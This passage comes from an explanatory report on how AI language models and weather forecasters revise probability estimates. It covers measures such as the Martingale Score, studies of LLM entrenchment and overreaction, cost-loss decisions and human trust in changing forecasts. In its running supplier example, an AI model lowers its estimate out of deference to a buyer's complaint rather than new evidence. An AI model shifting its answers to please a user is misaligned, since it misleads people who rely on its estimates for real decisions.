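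The researchers measure the rise in confidence with *Kendall's τ* (tau). This is the number of pairs of turns in a conversation in which the later confidence is higher, minus the number in which it is lower, divided by the total number of pairs. A steady rise scores 100% and a steady fall −100%. The supplier estimates of 60%, 75%, 40% and 70% contain three rising pairs and three falling ones, so τ is zero. The researchers measure calibration by taking the gap between average confidence and accuracy at each stage of the game, then averaging those gaps.

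The table gives the results for Llama3.1-70B. The last measure is the probability the model assigns to "yes" when asked whether the clues so far are enough to make its answer the only correct one.

| Source of the confidence figure | City game: calibration error (points) | City game: τ | Quiz: calibration error (points) | Quiz: τ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stated percentage | 66 | 17% | 39 | 47% |
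| Agreement among repeated answers | 57 | 3% | 16 | 41% |
| Probability that the answer is true | 80 | 3% | 37 | 59% |
| Probability that the clues are sufficient | 5 | 82% | 12 | 67% |

Asking about sufficiency worked far better in the city game because many cities fit the early clues. After two clues, a model may give a high probability to its guess of a tropical Asian city, but it can still give a low one when asked whether the clues are sufficient, because a dozen other cities also fit them. The advantage was smaller with Qwen2.5-72B, whose calibration error in the city game was still 28 points with the sufficiency question.

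The sufficiency question was also the best method for exchanges that contained no clue. In the city game, Llama3.1-70B's figure fell from 14% to 3% after an exchange without a clue, while the real clue raised it to 28%. Qwen2.5-72B failed this test because its figure fell by 12 points without a clue and by 13 after the real one. Stated percentages were also erratic. After a real clue, Llama3.1-70B's rose by 13 points, while Qwen2.5-7B's fell by 9.

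The format of the evidence affected confidence more than accuracy. When Zhang and colleagues condensed the clues into a single summary, accuracy changed by less than a percentage point on average, but Llama3.1-70B's sufficiency figure dropped from 35% to 15% in a game of twenty questions.

Steadily rising confidence is the wrong goal for most forecasts. A notice of a customs hold should lower the buyer's estimate, and by the martingale property nobody should be able to predict that the next message will raise that estimate. The sufficiency question doesn't apply directly to forecasts either, because no document available on Monday can establish what customs will do on Thursday.

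### The Martingale Score

Most of these tests need a right answer, a crowd or an outcome. He, Shirado and colleagues (2025), in *Martingale Score*, published in December 2025, need only the estimates themselves. They collect many pairs of successive estimates and fit a straight line that predicts the revision from the earlier estimate:

revision = M × earlier estimate + constant

The slope, M, is called the *Martingale Score*. A score of 0.1 means that when one estimate starts 10 points higher than another, its revision is on average 1 point further upward. A Bayesian's slope is zero because of the martingale property.

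A positive score means that high estimates tend to rise and low ones to fall. The forecaster keeps moving towards the side it already favoured, which He and colleagues call *entrenchment*. A negative score means the opposite, as happens when a forecaster overreacts to new information or forgets old information. A negative score usually goes with too much movement for the reduction in uncertainty, and a positive score with too little.

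The slope, M, does not capture one kind of predictable error. If reading the news raised every estimate by 16 points, the constant would be 16 points and M would still be zero, even though the rise was predictable.

He and colleagues tested six models on three tasks: forecasting questions, contested opinions from the online forum r/ChangeMyView, and decisions on whether a conference should accept a research paper. The models reasoned in steps, and GPT-4o read each step and rated how strongly it favoured "yes". Its ratings correlated at 0.88 and 0.72 with those of two human readers. The table shows the scores for step-by-step reasoning without special instructions. All except GPT-4o's forecasting score differ significantly from zero.

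| Model | Forecasting | Contested opinions | Paper decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | +0.002 | +0.067 | +0.073 |
| DeepSeek R1 | +0.021 | +0.050 | +0.068 |
| DeepSeek V3 | +0.034 | +0.116 | +0.103 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | +0.076 | +0.121 | +0.101 |
| Llama 4 Scout | +0.035 | +0.142 | +0.089 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | +0.018 | +0.104 | +0.082 |

The models entrenched least on forecasting, where the average over all prompts was 0.037 per reasoning step. Even this small effect adds up over many steps. If a model starts at 80% and each step increases the estimate's distance from 50% by 3.7%, the first step adds only about 1 point, but after ten steps the estimate is 93%, without any new evidence.

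Telling the models to think critically barely lowered the average score across tasks, from 0.075 to 0.072. Having a model debate a copy of itself had more effect on forecasting, where none of the 18 scores differed significantly from zero and 12 were negative. On paper decisions, though, debates often produced more entrenchment than ordinary reasoning did.

Greater entrenchment was associated with less accurate forecasts. On the trend line for step-by-step reasoning, the Brier score was slightly better than that of always forecasting 50% when the Martingale Score was zero, and worse when it was 0.04. The association remained when He and colleagues controlled for factors such as the choice of model and prompt. But it is a correlation between setups, and they could not show it for paper decisions, perhaps because the decisions themselves are noisy.

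This study covers what models do with their own reasoning, and He and colleagues leave the response to outside evidence for later work. In the supplier conversation, their result is more relevant to the final 70%, when the assistant worked through the dates, than to the rise after the dispatch notice.

### How noise distorts the score

Random error pushes the Martingale Score down. Suppose the assistant's underlying estimate is 70% but it happens to state 74%. The earlier estimate is then too high, and the next revision will probably be too low, because the next error is unlikely to be as large in the same direction. Over many pairs, this makes a perfectly rational forecaster seem to overreact. Akke, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Sequential Decision Making Under Uncertainty in Biochemical Domains*, work out the size of the bias. If the underlying estimates have variance V and the errors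 have variance σ², a rational forecaster's measured slope is

−σ² ÷ (V + σ²)

With a standard deviation of 20 points between questions and 4 points of error, the slope is −0.0016 ÷ 0.0416, or about −0.038. An error of only 4 points would hide entrenchment of nearly the size that He and colleagues measured on forecasting. If GPT-4o's ratings contained independent errors that large, the true slope would be about 0.08 rather than the 0.037 they measured. Noise lowers the slope, so it can't explain their finding of entrenchment, but a negative score is suspect until someone has corrected for noise.

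Akke and colleagues' correction uses the estimate before the earlier one. With three successive estimates b₁, b₂ and b₃, they calculate

corrected M = Cov(b₃ − b₂, b₁) ÷ Cov(b₂, b₁)

where Cov is the covariance, a measure of how far two quantities rise and fall together. The error in b₁ appears in neither b₂ nor b₃, so it no longer creates a false link between the estimate and the revision. In 300 simulated runs of a rational agent with noisy readings, the ordinary score was −0.035 and the corrected one +0.002, which is indistinguishable from zero. They make a similar correction for the extra movement that noise creates. Both corrections assume that errors in successive estimates are independent, which would fail if an assistant repeated its earlier misreading of the notice.

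Researchers applied the corrected tests in September 2026 to GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Kimi K2.5, Qwen3.5 and GLM-4.7. Each model planned laboratory experiments, such as choosing ingredients for a chemical reaction, and received the results of one batch before choosing the next. Another model read the planning model's reasoning and estimated the probability that the planning model assigned to each ingredient being in the best recipe.

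All five models overreacted to the results on every dataset in the analysis. Their beliefs moved about three times as much after the first batch as after later ones, as if the first few results had overwritten most of the models' prior knowledge. Replacing the chemical names with generic labels, or with unrelated words such as kinds of car and tree, did not change the pattern. Akke and colleagues think the models rely too much on data already in the conversation. When they removed the list of past results but left the model a statistical tool trained on them, the model explored more widely.

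### Training the drift away

An AI's probability estimates can drift even without new information. In *From Drift to Coherence* (June 2026), Kim, Lee and colleagues had Llama-3.1-8B and OLMo-3-7B answer the same multiple-choice question many times in a row, with each answer depending on the earlier ones. A coherent model's average probabilities should stay the same throughout, but Llama's shifted noticeably over about the first five answers and then settled.

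Kim and colleagues treat the probabilities a model settles on as its real estimates and try to get it to reach them sooner. One method collects up to five independent answers beforehand and puts them in the prompt. The other retrains the model so that its early predictions match its later ones. Both reduced the drift, and using them together reduced it most.

Calibration did not always improve with consistency. On a set of science questions, Llama's calibration error was 12.5 points when it was asked directly. After retraining, the error was 8.5 points with five answers in the prompt but 19.4 points with one. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that a model can be consistent and still be badly calibrated. Their training also offers little guidance on how a model should respond to a dispatch notice, because a model that never changed its estimate would show no drift.

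### Underreaction, entrenchment and overreaction

The findings conflict less once they are sorted by what reached the model.

| Study | Date | Models | What reached the model | Usual error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yuan and colleagues | September 2025 | Six small open models | One news item | Moved too little |
| He and colleagues | December 2025 | GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash and four others | Its own reasoning | Entrenched |
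| Samanta and colleagues | July 2026 | Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 | Coin flips | Small models moved too little, large ones often too far |
| Lu and Zhang | September 2026 | Qwen2.5-7B and Hermes 3 8B | Several news articles | Rose too far |
| Akke and colleagues | September 2026 | GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and three others | Experimental results | Overreacted, most of all at first |

Akke and colleagues point out that entrenchment had appeared where models had extensive background knowledge of the subject and received no data. In that situation, a model builds on its first answer. Their laboratory task supplied both background knowledge and data, and the data had more influence. The same assistant could therefore become entrenched in its first answer while it reasons and overreact when the buyer pastes in a document.

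A plausible common cause is that models respond to what they are shown without carefully weighing how much it proves. People made a similar mistake in the card experiment by Augenblick and colleagues, and Akke and colleagues cite earlier work in which language models also overreacted to weak signals in such tasks. This explanation is tentative because the studies used different models and different kinds of evidence. The finding that models change their estimates too little in response to real news comes entirely from models with at most 8 billion parameters.

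The buyer's most practical worry is repeated evidence. Suppose the dispatch notice doubles the odds, and the buyer then pastes in an invoice and an email that both repeat its date. The three documents amount to one piece of evidence, so the estimate should stay at 75%. An assistant that doubled the odds for each document would reach 12:1, or 92%.

### How good AI forecasters have become

The best AI systems forecast very well despite these faults. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) compares ten professional forecasters from Metaculus with a team of the ten best bots. The professionals won by 0.26 points per question, a gap so small that two equally good teams would usually differ by more (p = 0.935). Their lead had been 20.03 points in the second quarter of 2025 and 1.25 in spring 2026. Four of the ten professionals individually beat every bot. The result also depends heavily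 on which bots are included, since a team of all 274 trailed the professionals by 12.08 points.

In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* compared AI models with people who have outstanding forecasting records. On some questions, the benchmark gives forecasters the current prediction market price, which is already a good forecast, so they could do well by copying it. Dominus (2026) calculates in *The Copier Line* that by 11 August, 442 forecasters had scored worse than the price they received and none had reliably beaten it.

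Accuracy in these contests does not show that a system revises its estimates well. A forecaster can top a leaderboard by answering every question once and never revising. A forecaster can even be well calibrated at every turn and still revise poorly, as the one who used only the latest tracking report did. The bots in these contests are also often built for forecasting, with their own searches and ways of combining several answers, while the buyer is talking to a general assistant that reads the buyer's complaints as well as the evidence.

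## Which estimate to use and whether to wait for the next

The buyer in the supplier example has four estimates and must decide whether to order backup pumps. Suppose ordering them makes sense whenever the chance of on-time delivery is below two-thirds. Every revision then reverses the decision, so whether the buyer orders the pumps depends on which estimate they act on, and when.

### The latest estimate or an average

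If a forecaster retains everything learned so far, as Regnier's norm requires, its latest estimate is the best one, and averaging in earlier estimates would only give the newest information too little weight.

Noise changes the answer. Suppose each stated estimate is a sound estimate plus an independent random error with variance σ², and that the evidence arriving between two estimates shifts the sound one by an amount with variance D². The latest estimate then has an error variance of σ². The older one has σ² + D², because it also misses the news. The best average weights each estimate in inverse proportion to its error variance, so the older one gets a weight of

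σ² ÷ (2σ² + D²)

With no news, D is zero and the weight on the earlier estimate is one half, so a plain average is best. If the random errors have a standard deviation of 4 points and news typically moves the estimate by 4 points, the weight falls to a third. If news typically moves it by 15 points, as the dispatch notice did, the weight is only 6%. A plain average would then add 0.0064 to the expected Brier score, four times as much as using the latest estimate alone.

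Averaging can also help when a forecaster forgets earlier evidence. The forecaster who used only the latest of two tracking reports had an expected Brier score of 0.160. Averaging that forecaster's two estimates lowers the score to 0.131, because the first estimate reflects the forgotten report. The Bayesian still does better, at 0.118, because two favourable reports together justify 94%, while averaging 80% and 80% gives only 80%.

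A figure between 70% and 75% is reasonable, since both of those estimates take the dispatch notice into account and noise alone could explain the gap between them. Averaging all four supplier estimates would give 61%, but the evidence doesn't support doing that. The first estimate came before the notice, and the third reflects the buyer's disbelief. Random errors tend to cancel in an average, but the AI's deference to the buyer doesn't, so a quarter of the 35-point drop would remain.

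### How weather services reuse old forecasts

Weather services often combine the latest forecasts with slightly older ones in a *lagged ensemble*, a set of runs that start from observations taken at different times. This provides more runs with little extra computing, and the UK Met Office uses it to enlarge its global ensemble. In *Short-Range Numerical Weather Prediction Using Time-Lagged Ensembles*, Lu, Yuan and colleagues built one from the hourly forecasts of a single American model and improved predictions for one to three hours ahead.

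ECMWF advises forecasters to treat the newest runs as rather more likely, since they use the most recent observations. If an older run contains something more extreme, forecasters should still give it a small probability. For the buyer, this would mean remembering a customs problem from an earlier answer, even if the latest one leaves it out.

Most lagged ensembles are cruder than that advice. Marchal, Bouttier and Nuissier (2025), in *Is considering (in)consistency between runs so useless for weather forecasting?*, point out that they usually count all runs equally, and that the few attempts to weight runs differently have failed. With equal weights, the order of the runs makes no difference. Two forecasts of light rain followed by two of heavy rain produce the same lagged ensemble as the reverse sequence, although a forecaster would probably see the first sequence as a growing threat and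 the second as a fading one.

Lagged ensembles can also test whether a model's successive forecasts differ enough. In *A Practical Probabilistic Benchmark for AI Weather Models*, Brenowitz, Cohen and colleagues (2024) built these ensembles for several AI weather models and found that the spread was too small for some models whose single forecasts were highly accurate. Anyone who treated agreement between those models' successive forecasts as a measure of certainty would have been overconfident.

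### Asking an AI again

The nearest equivalent for the buyer is to put the same facts into several fresh chats and average the answers. If single answers have a standard deviation of 4 points, averaging five reduces it to 1.8. This barely changes the Brier score, but it can matter near a decision threshold. Suppose the assistant's answers centre on 70%, and the buyer orders backup pumps if the estimate is below 66.7%. A single answer would fall below the threshold about 20% of the time, and the average of five about 3%.

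Averaging repeated answers helps little when they already agree. In *CFOs Meet LLMs*, only about 4% of the variance in forecasts came from differences between repeats, so averaging three repeats would remove less than 3% of the total variance. Averaging also doesn't remove an error that all the answers share, such as a misunderstanding about customs, although the average will look more precise than a single answer.

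Another advantage of a fresh chat is that it leaves out the buyer's objections. In tests by Zhang, Li and colleagues, measuring confidence from the original question alone removed most of the calibration error that objections had caused in Llama. Qwen's error stayed high, so removing the conversation helps only if the conversation caused the error.

Combining forecasts also had mixed results in Lu and Zhang's news experiment. Taking the median reduced Qwen2.5-7B's overreaction to the articles, but the model still did worse than with no news, because most of the separate forecasts had the same fault.

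The buyer should paste the notice and the relevant dates into each new chat, and leave out the complaint and the earlier estimates. Five answers from the original conversation would be less informative than five from new chats, because each would depend on the ones before it.

### Jumpiness as a sign of error

How much a forecast has changed may be a poor guide to how far to trust it. Pappenberger, Cloke and colleagues (2011), in *On forecast (in)consistency in a hydro-meteorological chain*, note that forecasters commonly use consistency as a quick guide to uncertainty. Older studies seemed to support this practice, typically finding a correlation of about 0.3 between jumps in a forecast and its errors, but Pappenberger and colleagues call that correlation a statistical artefact, following earlier work by Persson and Grazzini.

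Their argument is easiest to see with forecasts that are pure guesswork. Let f be the older forecast, g the latest and a the outcome, all independent and with variance σ². The jump is g − f and the error is g − a. Each has variance 2σ², and their covariance is σ², because g appears in both. The correlation between the jump and the error is therefore

σ² ÷ 2σ² = 0.5

So a correlation appears even though neither forecast has any skill. The correlation is still useful as a sign that a noisy forecast that has just jumped upwards is probably too high, which is also why averaging helps with noise. If a forecaster uses all the evidence, the correlation is zero, because otherwise the forecaster could use the jump to correct the forecast.

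Pappenberger and colleagues also observe that weather models were more consistent 20 to 30 years earlier, when they were cruder. Lowering the resolution of a modern model would make its forecasts more consistent but less accurate.

In *Jumpiness in ensemble forecasts of Atlantic tropical cyclone tracks* (2024), Richardson, Cloke and colleagues tested the idea on storms from 2019 to 2021. They measured each forecast's error, its spread (how far apart the ensemble's runs were) and, using the divergence measure, how much it had changed from the forecast 12 hours earlier. The table shows how closely the change and the spread each correlated with the error.

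| Centre | Change, 3 days ahead | Spread, 3 days ahead | Change, 4.5 days ahead | Spread, 4.5 days ahead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ECMWF | 0.18 | 0.45 | 0.29 | 0.67 |
| UK Met Office | 0.22 | 0.38 | 0.42 | 0.41 |
| US National Centers for Environmental Prediction | 0.07 | 0.29 | 0.19 | 0.44 |

Spread was the better guide in every case except the Met Office's forecasts at 4.5 days, where the two were about equal. Over whole sequences of forecasts, those with more flip-flops had, if anything, slightly smaller errors. The correlation between the Divergence Index and the average error was −0.30 for ECMWF and the American centre and −0.01 for the Met Office. The average change between forecasts, which includes steady trends, correlated with the average error at 0.54 to 0.67, probably because a sequence that starts far from the truth has a large early error and has to move a long way to correct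 it. Even so, individual cases varied widely, and some steady sequences had large errors.

Forecasts that have stopped changing can still mislead, as those for Hurricane Laura show. Laura became a tropical storm on 20 August 2020 and struck Louisiana early on 27 August. ECMWF's first forecasts put the storm too far east. Its forecasts then flip-flopped until midday on 24 August, when they settled on a western track. The storm came ashore at the eastern edge of the predicted range. All but one of the forecasts for its position just before landfall had a range that included the true position. ECMWF issued the one that missed on 25 August, after the flip-flopping had stopped.

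In a later study of where storms form, Richardson and colleagues found the jumpiest forecasts in the central and eastern Atlantic, where ECMWF's forecasts were more skilful. Forecasts were also jumpier for storms whose first signs appeared further ahead of their formation. A system that detects a possible storm a week early has many more chances to change its forecast than one that detects nothing until the day before.

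Jumpiness is better evidence about a forecasting system than about a single forecast. Before September 2020, the American ensemble's storm tracks changed significantly more from one forecast to the next than those of the other two centres, and its spread was much too small. An upgrade widened the spread and raised the number of runs in each forecast from 21 to 31, and the difference in jumpiness disappeared. Likewise, an assistant whose estimates often swing by 30 points without new evidence is unreliable, but a swing in one conversation doesn't show that its latest answer is wrong.

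### Risks that persist from run to run

Marchal and colleagues argue that past runs can still be useful once a new one is available. Forecasters at Météo-France, the French weather service, had told them that a risk that keeps appearing in successive runs deserves more attention than one that has just appeared. The team tested this on the service's regional ensemble, a set of 17 simulations that is run again four times a day. The forecasts gave the probability that the next day's rainfall would exceed a given amount within 25 km of each of 164 weather stations, and covered a year from July 2022.

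The study counted how many of the day's three earlier forecasts had also contained each risk in the latest one. A forecast contained a risk if at least one of its 17 runs exceeded the threshold. On average, the latest forecast was well calibrated, but it generally overestimated risks that had just appeared and underestimated those that all three earlier forecasts had contained. The underestimates were worst at low probabilities, where a forecaster is most likely to dismiss a risk.

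They then fitted a statistical correction. For rainfall above 30 mm, it raised a 20% probability to about 30% if the risk had been present all day. If the risk was new, it cut the probability almost to zero, whatever probability the latest forecast gave. The correction improved calibration for both the latest forecast and the lagged ensemble, but it made neither better at distinguishing wet days from dry ones.

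These results conflict with the hurricane study less than they seem to. Marchal and colleagues suggest that persistence may help only because the ensemble is small. With 17 runs, a real 5% risk has a 42% chance of not appearing in any of them, so one forecast can easily miss a risk that the previous one showed, which they describe as a kind of "memory loss". A larger ensemble might benefit much less from persistence. Random gaps probably don't explain everything, though. If they did, pooling the day's four forecasts into 68 runs should have removed most of the bias, and it didn't. The ensemble may also fail to represent some sources of uncertainty.

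An AI assistant may fail to recall a relevant risk. If three of four fresh chats mention a customs backlog and the latest does not, the buyer shouldn't assume that the backlog has cleared unless the latest answer gives a reason for leaving it out. Repeated mentions within a single conversation are much weaker evidence of a backlog than mentions in separate chats, because the assistant can reuse what it wrote earlier.

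### Acting now or waiting

Once the buyer has settled on an estimate, they still have to decide whether to act on it immediately. The first answer, for example, gave a 60% chance of on-time delivery and so a 40% chance of a late one. If the pumps are late and the factory has no backup, it loses $6,000. Backup pumps cost $2,000 today or $3,000 after the next estimate.

Weather researchers analyse such choices with the *cost-loss model*. Protection is worth buying if it costs less than the expected loss, so the probability of the loss must exceed the cost divided by the loss. Today's threshold is $2,000 ÷ $6,000, or 33%, which corresponds to the earlier two-thirds chance of on-time delivery. Later it will be $3,000 ÷ $6,000, or 50%. If the probability of the loss is 40%, buying now costs $2,000 and never buying costs 0.4 × $6,000 = $2,400 on average, so buying now is better under this simple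 model.

But the buyer can also wait. Suppose the next estimate of the chance of lateness will be 80% with probability 0.4, or 13.3% with probability 0.6. These average 40%, as the martingale property requires. At 80%, the buyer pays $3,000 for backup pumps. At 13.3%, the buyer takes the risk, which costs $800 on average. The expected cost of waiting is

0.4 × $3,000 + 0.6 × $800 = $1,680

Waiting therefore saves $320 compared with buying now, even though the pumps will cost more later.

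Now suppose the next estimate will be either 45% or 35%, with equal probability. Neither reaches the later threshold of 50%, so the buyer won't buy backup pumps either way. Waiting then has the same expected cost as never buying, $2,400, and the buyer should act now. The present estimate is 40% in both examples, but they differ in how far the next one is likely to move.

The table shows the cost of waiting when the estimate is equally likely to rise or fall by the same amount.

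| Next estimate of the chance of lateness | Expected cost of waiting |
|---|---|
| 35% or 45% | $2,400 |
| 25% or 55% | $2,250 |
| 15% or 65% | $1,950 |
| 5% or 75% | $1,650 |

Waiting beats buying now only if the revision will be larger than about 23 points and reflect real evidence. Suppose the assistant's next answer will be 80% or 13.3% purely because of noise, while the true chance stays at 40%. A buyer who trusts those numbers will pay $3,000 in four cases out of ten and face an expected loss of $2,400 in the other six. The average cost is $2,640, which is worse than either buying now or never buying.

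Preparing for a hurricane poses the same problem with much higher stakes. *A Dynamic Decision Model Applied to Hurricane Landfall* (Regnier and Harr, 2006) treats preparation as a series of linked decisions, in which the person in charge takes into account that later forecasts will be more accurate. It combines this with a statistical model of how hurricanes move. Regnier and Harr criticise the usual analysis because it treats preparation as a single decision based on the current probability of a strike, which leaves out the value of waiting for a better forecast.

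Waiting is often impossible because preparation takes time. *Public Evacuation Decisions and Hurricane Track Uncertainty* calculates that if officials accept at most a 10% chance of failing to evacuate before a hurricane strikes, at least 76% of their evacuations will be false alarms, and in some places more than 90%. A sensible policy can therefore produce a high rate of unnecessary precautions. If the buyer always orders backup pumps at a 33% chance of lateness, two orders in three will be unnecessary.

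Paying to postpone the decision can be worthwhile. If the supplier of the backup pumps agreed to hold today's price until the next estimate, the expected cost in the first example would fall from $1,680 to 0.4 × $2,000 + 0.6 × $800 = $1,280. The buyer should be willing to pay up to $400 for that agreement. In the second example the agreement would be worth nothing, because the buyer would order the pumps whether the next estimate was 35% or 45%.

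Sudden changes can make either choice expensive. In a 2011 paper discussed by Marchal and colleagues, McLay studied how changing forecasts affect the cost of decisions, using "sneak" for a large, rapid rise in an event's probability shortly before it is due and "phantom" for a similar fall. In the supplier example, a sneak might take the chance of lateness from 20% to 80%. A buyer who saw no need for backup pumps at 20% would then pay $3,000 for them instead of $2,000. A phantom might take the chance from 60% to 5% after the buyer has spent $2,000 on backup pumps, leaving an expected cost of lateness of only $300. Neither shows that the forecaster made a mistake, since good evidence sometimes arrives late.

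### How much the next estimate will change

Jewson, Scher and Messori (2020), in *Decide Now or Wait for the Next Forecast?*, turn the choice into a general rule. Let q be the chance that the next estimate will be high enough to justify protection, and s the chance of the loss if it isn't. The expected cost of waiting is then

q × later cost of protection + (1 − q) × s × loss

In the first supplier example, q is 0.4 and s is 13.3%, which gives $1,680 again. An ordinary forecast supplies neither number. Jewson and colleagues show how to estimate them from past forecast errors. If the forecast already uses all the available information, the error that remains after a revision is unrelated to the revision itself. The variances then add up, so that

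variance of the revision = variance of the earlier error − variance of the later error

They tested the method on summer temperatures in Stockholm. Forecast errors had a standard deviation of 4.21 degrees at 108 hours ahead and 3.79 degrees at 36 hours ahead. The revision between the two forecasts therefore had a variance of 4.21² − 3.79², or about 3.4, and a standard deviation of about 1.8 degrees. From this they simulated many possible later forecasts and counted how many would justify protection.

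Jewson and colleagues compared their rule with three simpler ones on 2,760 days, for a range of costs. The simpler rules were to always wait for the later forecast, to always decide on the earlier one, or to apply the basic cost-loss threshold each time without considering the value of waiting. Their rule gave the best results overall, but it did worse than the repeated threshold in some cases where late protection cost half the possible loss or more. On artificial forecasts that met all the assumptions of their rule, none of the simpler rules did better.

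Similarly, when a rational forecaster revises a probability, the expected squared revision equals the expected improvement in the Brier score. If estimates for one kind of order score 0.21 a week ahead and 0.17 three days ahead, the typical revision between those times is √(0.21 − 0.17) = 0.20, or 20 percentage points. Richardson and colleagues found a similar pattern in the hurricane forecasts, where the average divergence between successive ensembles roughly matched the average improvement in their error.

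In the *Forecast-Dojo* results, AI forecasts improved from one date to the next by about 0.036 where the most new evidence had appeared and 0.004 where the least had. These figures are halved to match the Brier score for a yes-or-no question. By a rough calculation, a rational forecaster who improved by those amounts would typically revise by about 19 and 6 points, both below the 23 points that would make waiting worthwhile for the buyer. But the models were not perfectly rational, so their actual revisions may have been larger or smaller, and news about world events may arrive at a different rate from news about shipments.

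Several researchers want weather services to publish this kind of information. *Information Forecasting for Hurricane Preparation* proposes an "information forecast", a numerical assessment of how good future forecasts will be. In *Decide now or wait for the next forecast?*, Messori, Jewson and Scher (2022) argue that services should consider telling users how forecasts usually change, based on the services' own records. *Communicating uncertainty in weather forecasts* (Messori, Jewson and Scher, 2025) shows how simple the statistic could be, using the example of someone deciding whether to drive to a client on a day when heavy rain may cause floods. That person would benefit from knowing that a forecast made one day ahead is better than one made five days ahead nine times out of ten.

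### What the buyer would need to know

The buyer can't look up any such figure for the assistant's estimates, because there is no record of how its estimates for similar orders changed or how much more accurate the later ones were. Even a good record could go out of date quickly. Richardson and colleagues warn that older hurricane forecasts may not represent the current systems, because upgrades changed how much the forecasts jumped. Developers replace AI models more often than hurricane forecasters upgrade their systems.

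The buyer also gains nothing by delaying a decision just to ask again, because the assistant's next estimate may rest on the same evidence. Waiting makes sense only for an event that will reveal something about the pumps, such as a customs decision or a scan at the port.

This suggests a rough substitute for the missing record. Suppose customs is expected to release the pumps by Thursday. In a fresh chat, the buyer can ask how likely the release is by then, and how likely a late delivery would be with and without it. If the assistant answers 60%, 13% and 80%, the buyer has all the numbers for the first example above and should wait until Thursday.

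The buyer should also check that the answers average to the current estimate. Here they do, since 0.6 × 13% + 0.4 × 80% is about 40%. If the assistant had answered 30% instead of 13%, the average would be 50%, and at least one of its numbers must be wrong. The difference could change the decision, because with 30%, waiting would cost 0.4 × $3,000 + 0.6 × $1,800 = $2,280, and the buyer should order the backup pumps today.

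## How people respond when a forecast changes

People react to the change in an estimate as well as to the new figure. Someone who sees an estimate fall from 75% to 40% may trust the assistant less or expect the next figure to be lower still. Psychologists have studied both reactions, mostly with forecasts of snow and climate change.

### Advising schools to close

*The Impact of Weather Forecast Inconsistency on User Trust* (Burgeno and Joslyn, 2020) reports three experiments in which psychology students at the University of Washington advised schools on whether to close on a Wednesday because of snow. Students saw one forecast on Monday, such as 4 inches, and another on Tuesday, and were told to advise closing if they expected at least 6 inches. They started with 120 points and lost 2 for each closure and 6 each time they kept a school open and at least 6 inches fell. They earned $1 for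 every 4 points they had left above 72. With these payoffs, closing makes sense when the chance of at least 6 inches exceeds 2 ÷ 6, or 33%, which is also the chance of lateness above which the buyer should order backup pumps today.

Students made 24 decisions each, of which 16 counted towards the main results and the rest were there to hide the pattern. In half of the 16, the forecast changed between Monday and Tuesday. Tuesday's forecast was exactly right half the time, and otherwise it was 2 inches off and on the wrong side of the 6-inch mark. It was wrong equally often whether or not it had changed, so a change was no reason to trust it less. After learning how much snow had fallen, the students rated their trust in the forecasts on a six-point scale.

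The table shows how much trust fell, in points on that scale, with the effect size (Cohen's d) in brackets. Cohen's d compares a difference with the variation in the ratings, and researchers conventionally call 0.2 small and 0.8 large.

| Experiment | Students analysed | Loss of trust when the forecast changed | Loss of trust when it was wrong | Trust in changed but accurate forecasts | Trust in steady but wrong forecasts |
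|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 363 | 0.14 (0.24) | 0.42 (0.79) | 3.25 | 2.96 |
| 2 | 162 | 0.20 (0.34) | 0.39 (0.69) | 3.29 | 3.10 |
| 3 | 158 | 0.35 (0.61) | 0.45 (0.79) | 3.21 | 3.11 |

Changes lowered trust in every experiment, but errors lowered it more. A forecaster who gets better information can either publish a change or repeat the outdated forecast, and the last two columns compare these options. In the first two experiments, students trusted the changed but accurate forecasts more than the outdated ones. In the third, the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.24).

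The negative effect of a change grew across the three experiments, probably because the researchers altered the forecasts to remove flaws in the design. In the first experiment, some changes were only 1 inch, and half of all changes didn't cross the 6-inch mark. In the second, every change was 2 inches, but half still didn't cross the mark. In the third, every change crossed it, so Monday's and Tuesday's forecasts always supported different decisions. Each experiment had different students, so this comparison is only suggestive. The third experiment is most like the supplier conversation, where every revision also reversed the decision.

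Students also rated their trust before they knew the outcome, when they still had to act on the forecast. Changes mattered less at that point, with effect sizes of 0.17, 0.24 and 0.39. Burgeno and Joslyn suggest that the outcome made changes look worse because it showed that at least one of two differing forecasts had been wrong.

Distrust didn't build up over repeated forecasts either. Each named service gave a block of six forecasts and was either always steady or always changeable. If changes had gradually damaged a service's reputation, trust should have fallen over its block. Trust showed a significant trend in only one of 24 blocks, although six forecasts may be too few to damage a reputation.

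An earlier experiment by Losee and Joslyn (2018) also found that people trusted consistent forecasts more. Its successive forecasts of thunderstorms and snow included changes between verbal categories, such as from a "dusting of snow" to "several inches". The loss of trust after a change therefore doesn't seem to depend on the forecast being a number.

### How much weight the latest forecast gets

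Students also estimated how much snow would fall, and Burgeno and Joslyn used these estimates to work out how much weight the students gave each forecast. When Tuesday's forecast was an inch higher, the students' estimates were 0.83, 0.85 and 0.79 inches higher in the three experiments. When Monday's forecast was an inch higher, their estimates were only 0.11, 0.04 and 0.13 inches higher.

Burgeno and Joslyn conclude that people understand that newer forecasts are usually better. That is true of weather forecasts, but not of every forecast in these experiments. In the main trials of the third experiment, when Monday's and Tuesday's forecasts differed, Monday's was right as often as Tuesday's. The midpoint would have had the smallest average squared error, yet students gave Tuesday's forecast about six times as much weight as Monday's. They probably brought this habit from everyday experience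 with weather forecasts, and eight trials with differing forecasts were too few to change it.

The same habit could mislead the buyer. If the buyer weights the estimates of 75% and 40% in the same ratio as the students in the third experiment, 0.13 to 0.79, the result is about 45%. That is low enough for the buyer to order backup pumps, even though the assistant received only a complaint between the two estimates. Unlike a new weather forecast, an assistant's newest estimate may only be a reaction to the latest message.

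A change can also make people less certain. In the first experiment, the students gave the smallest and largest amounts of snow that wouldn't surprise them. The average gap was 3.53 inches after a changed forecast and 3.35 after a steady one.

In the second experiment, changes also affected decisions. When Tuesday's forecast was 4 inches, students closed schools 9% of the time if Monday's had been the same and 23% of the time if it had been different. Burgeno and Joslyn interpret this as caution. But when Tuesday's forecast was 7 inches, a change slightly reduced closures, from 95% to 91%, which caution alone would not explain. Greater uncertainty would explain both results, because it makes 4 inches seem less safely below the threshold for closing schools and 7 inches less safely above it. Monday's forecast may also have influenced decisions directly, since in half of the cases where the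 forecast changed to 4 inches, it had been 6 inches on Monday.

### Forecasts from a real storm

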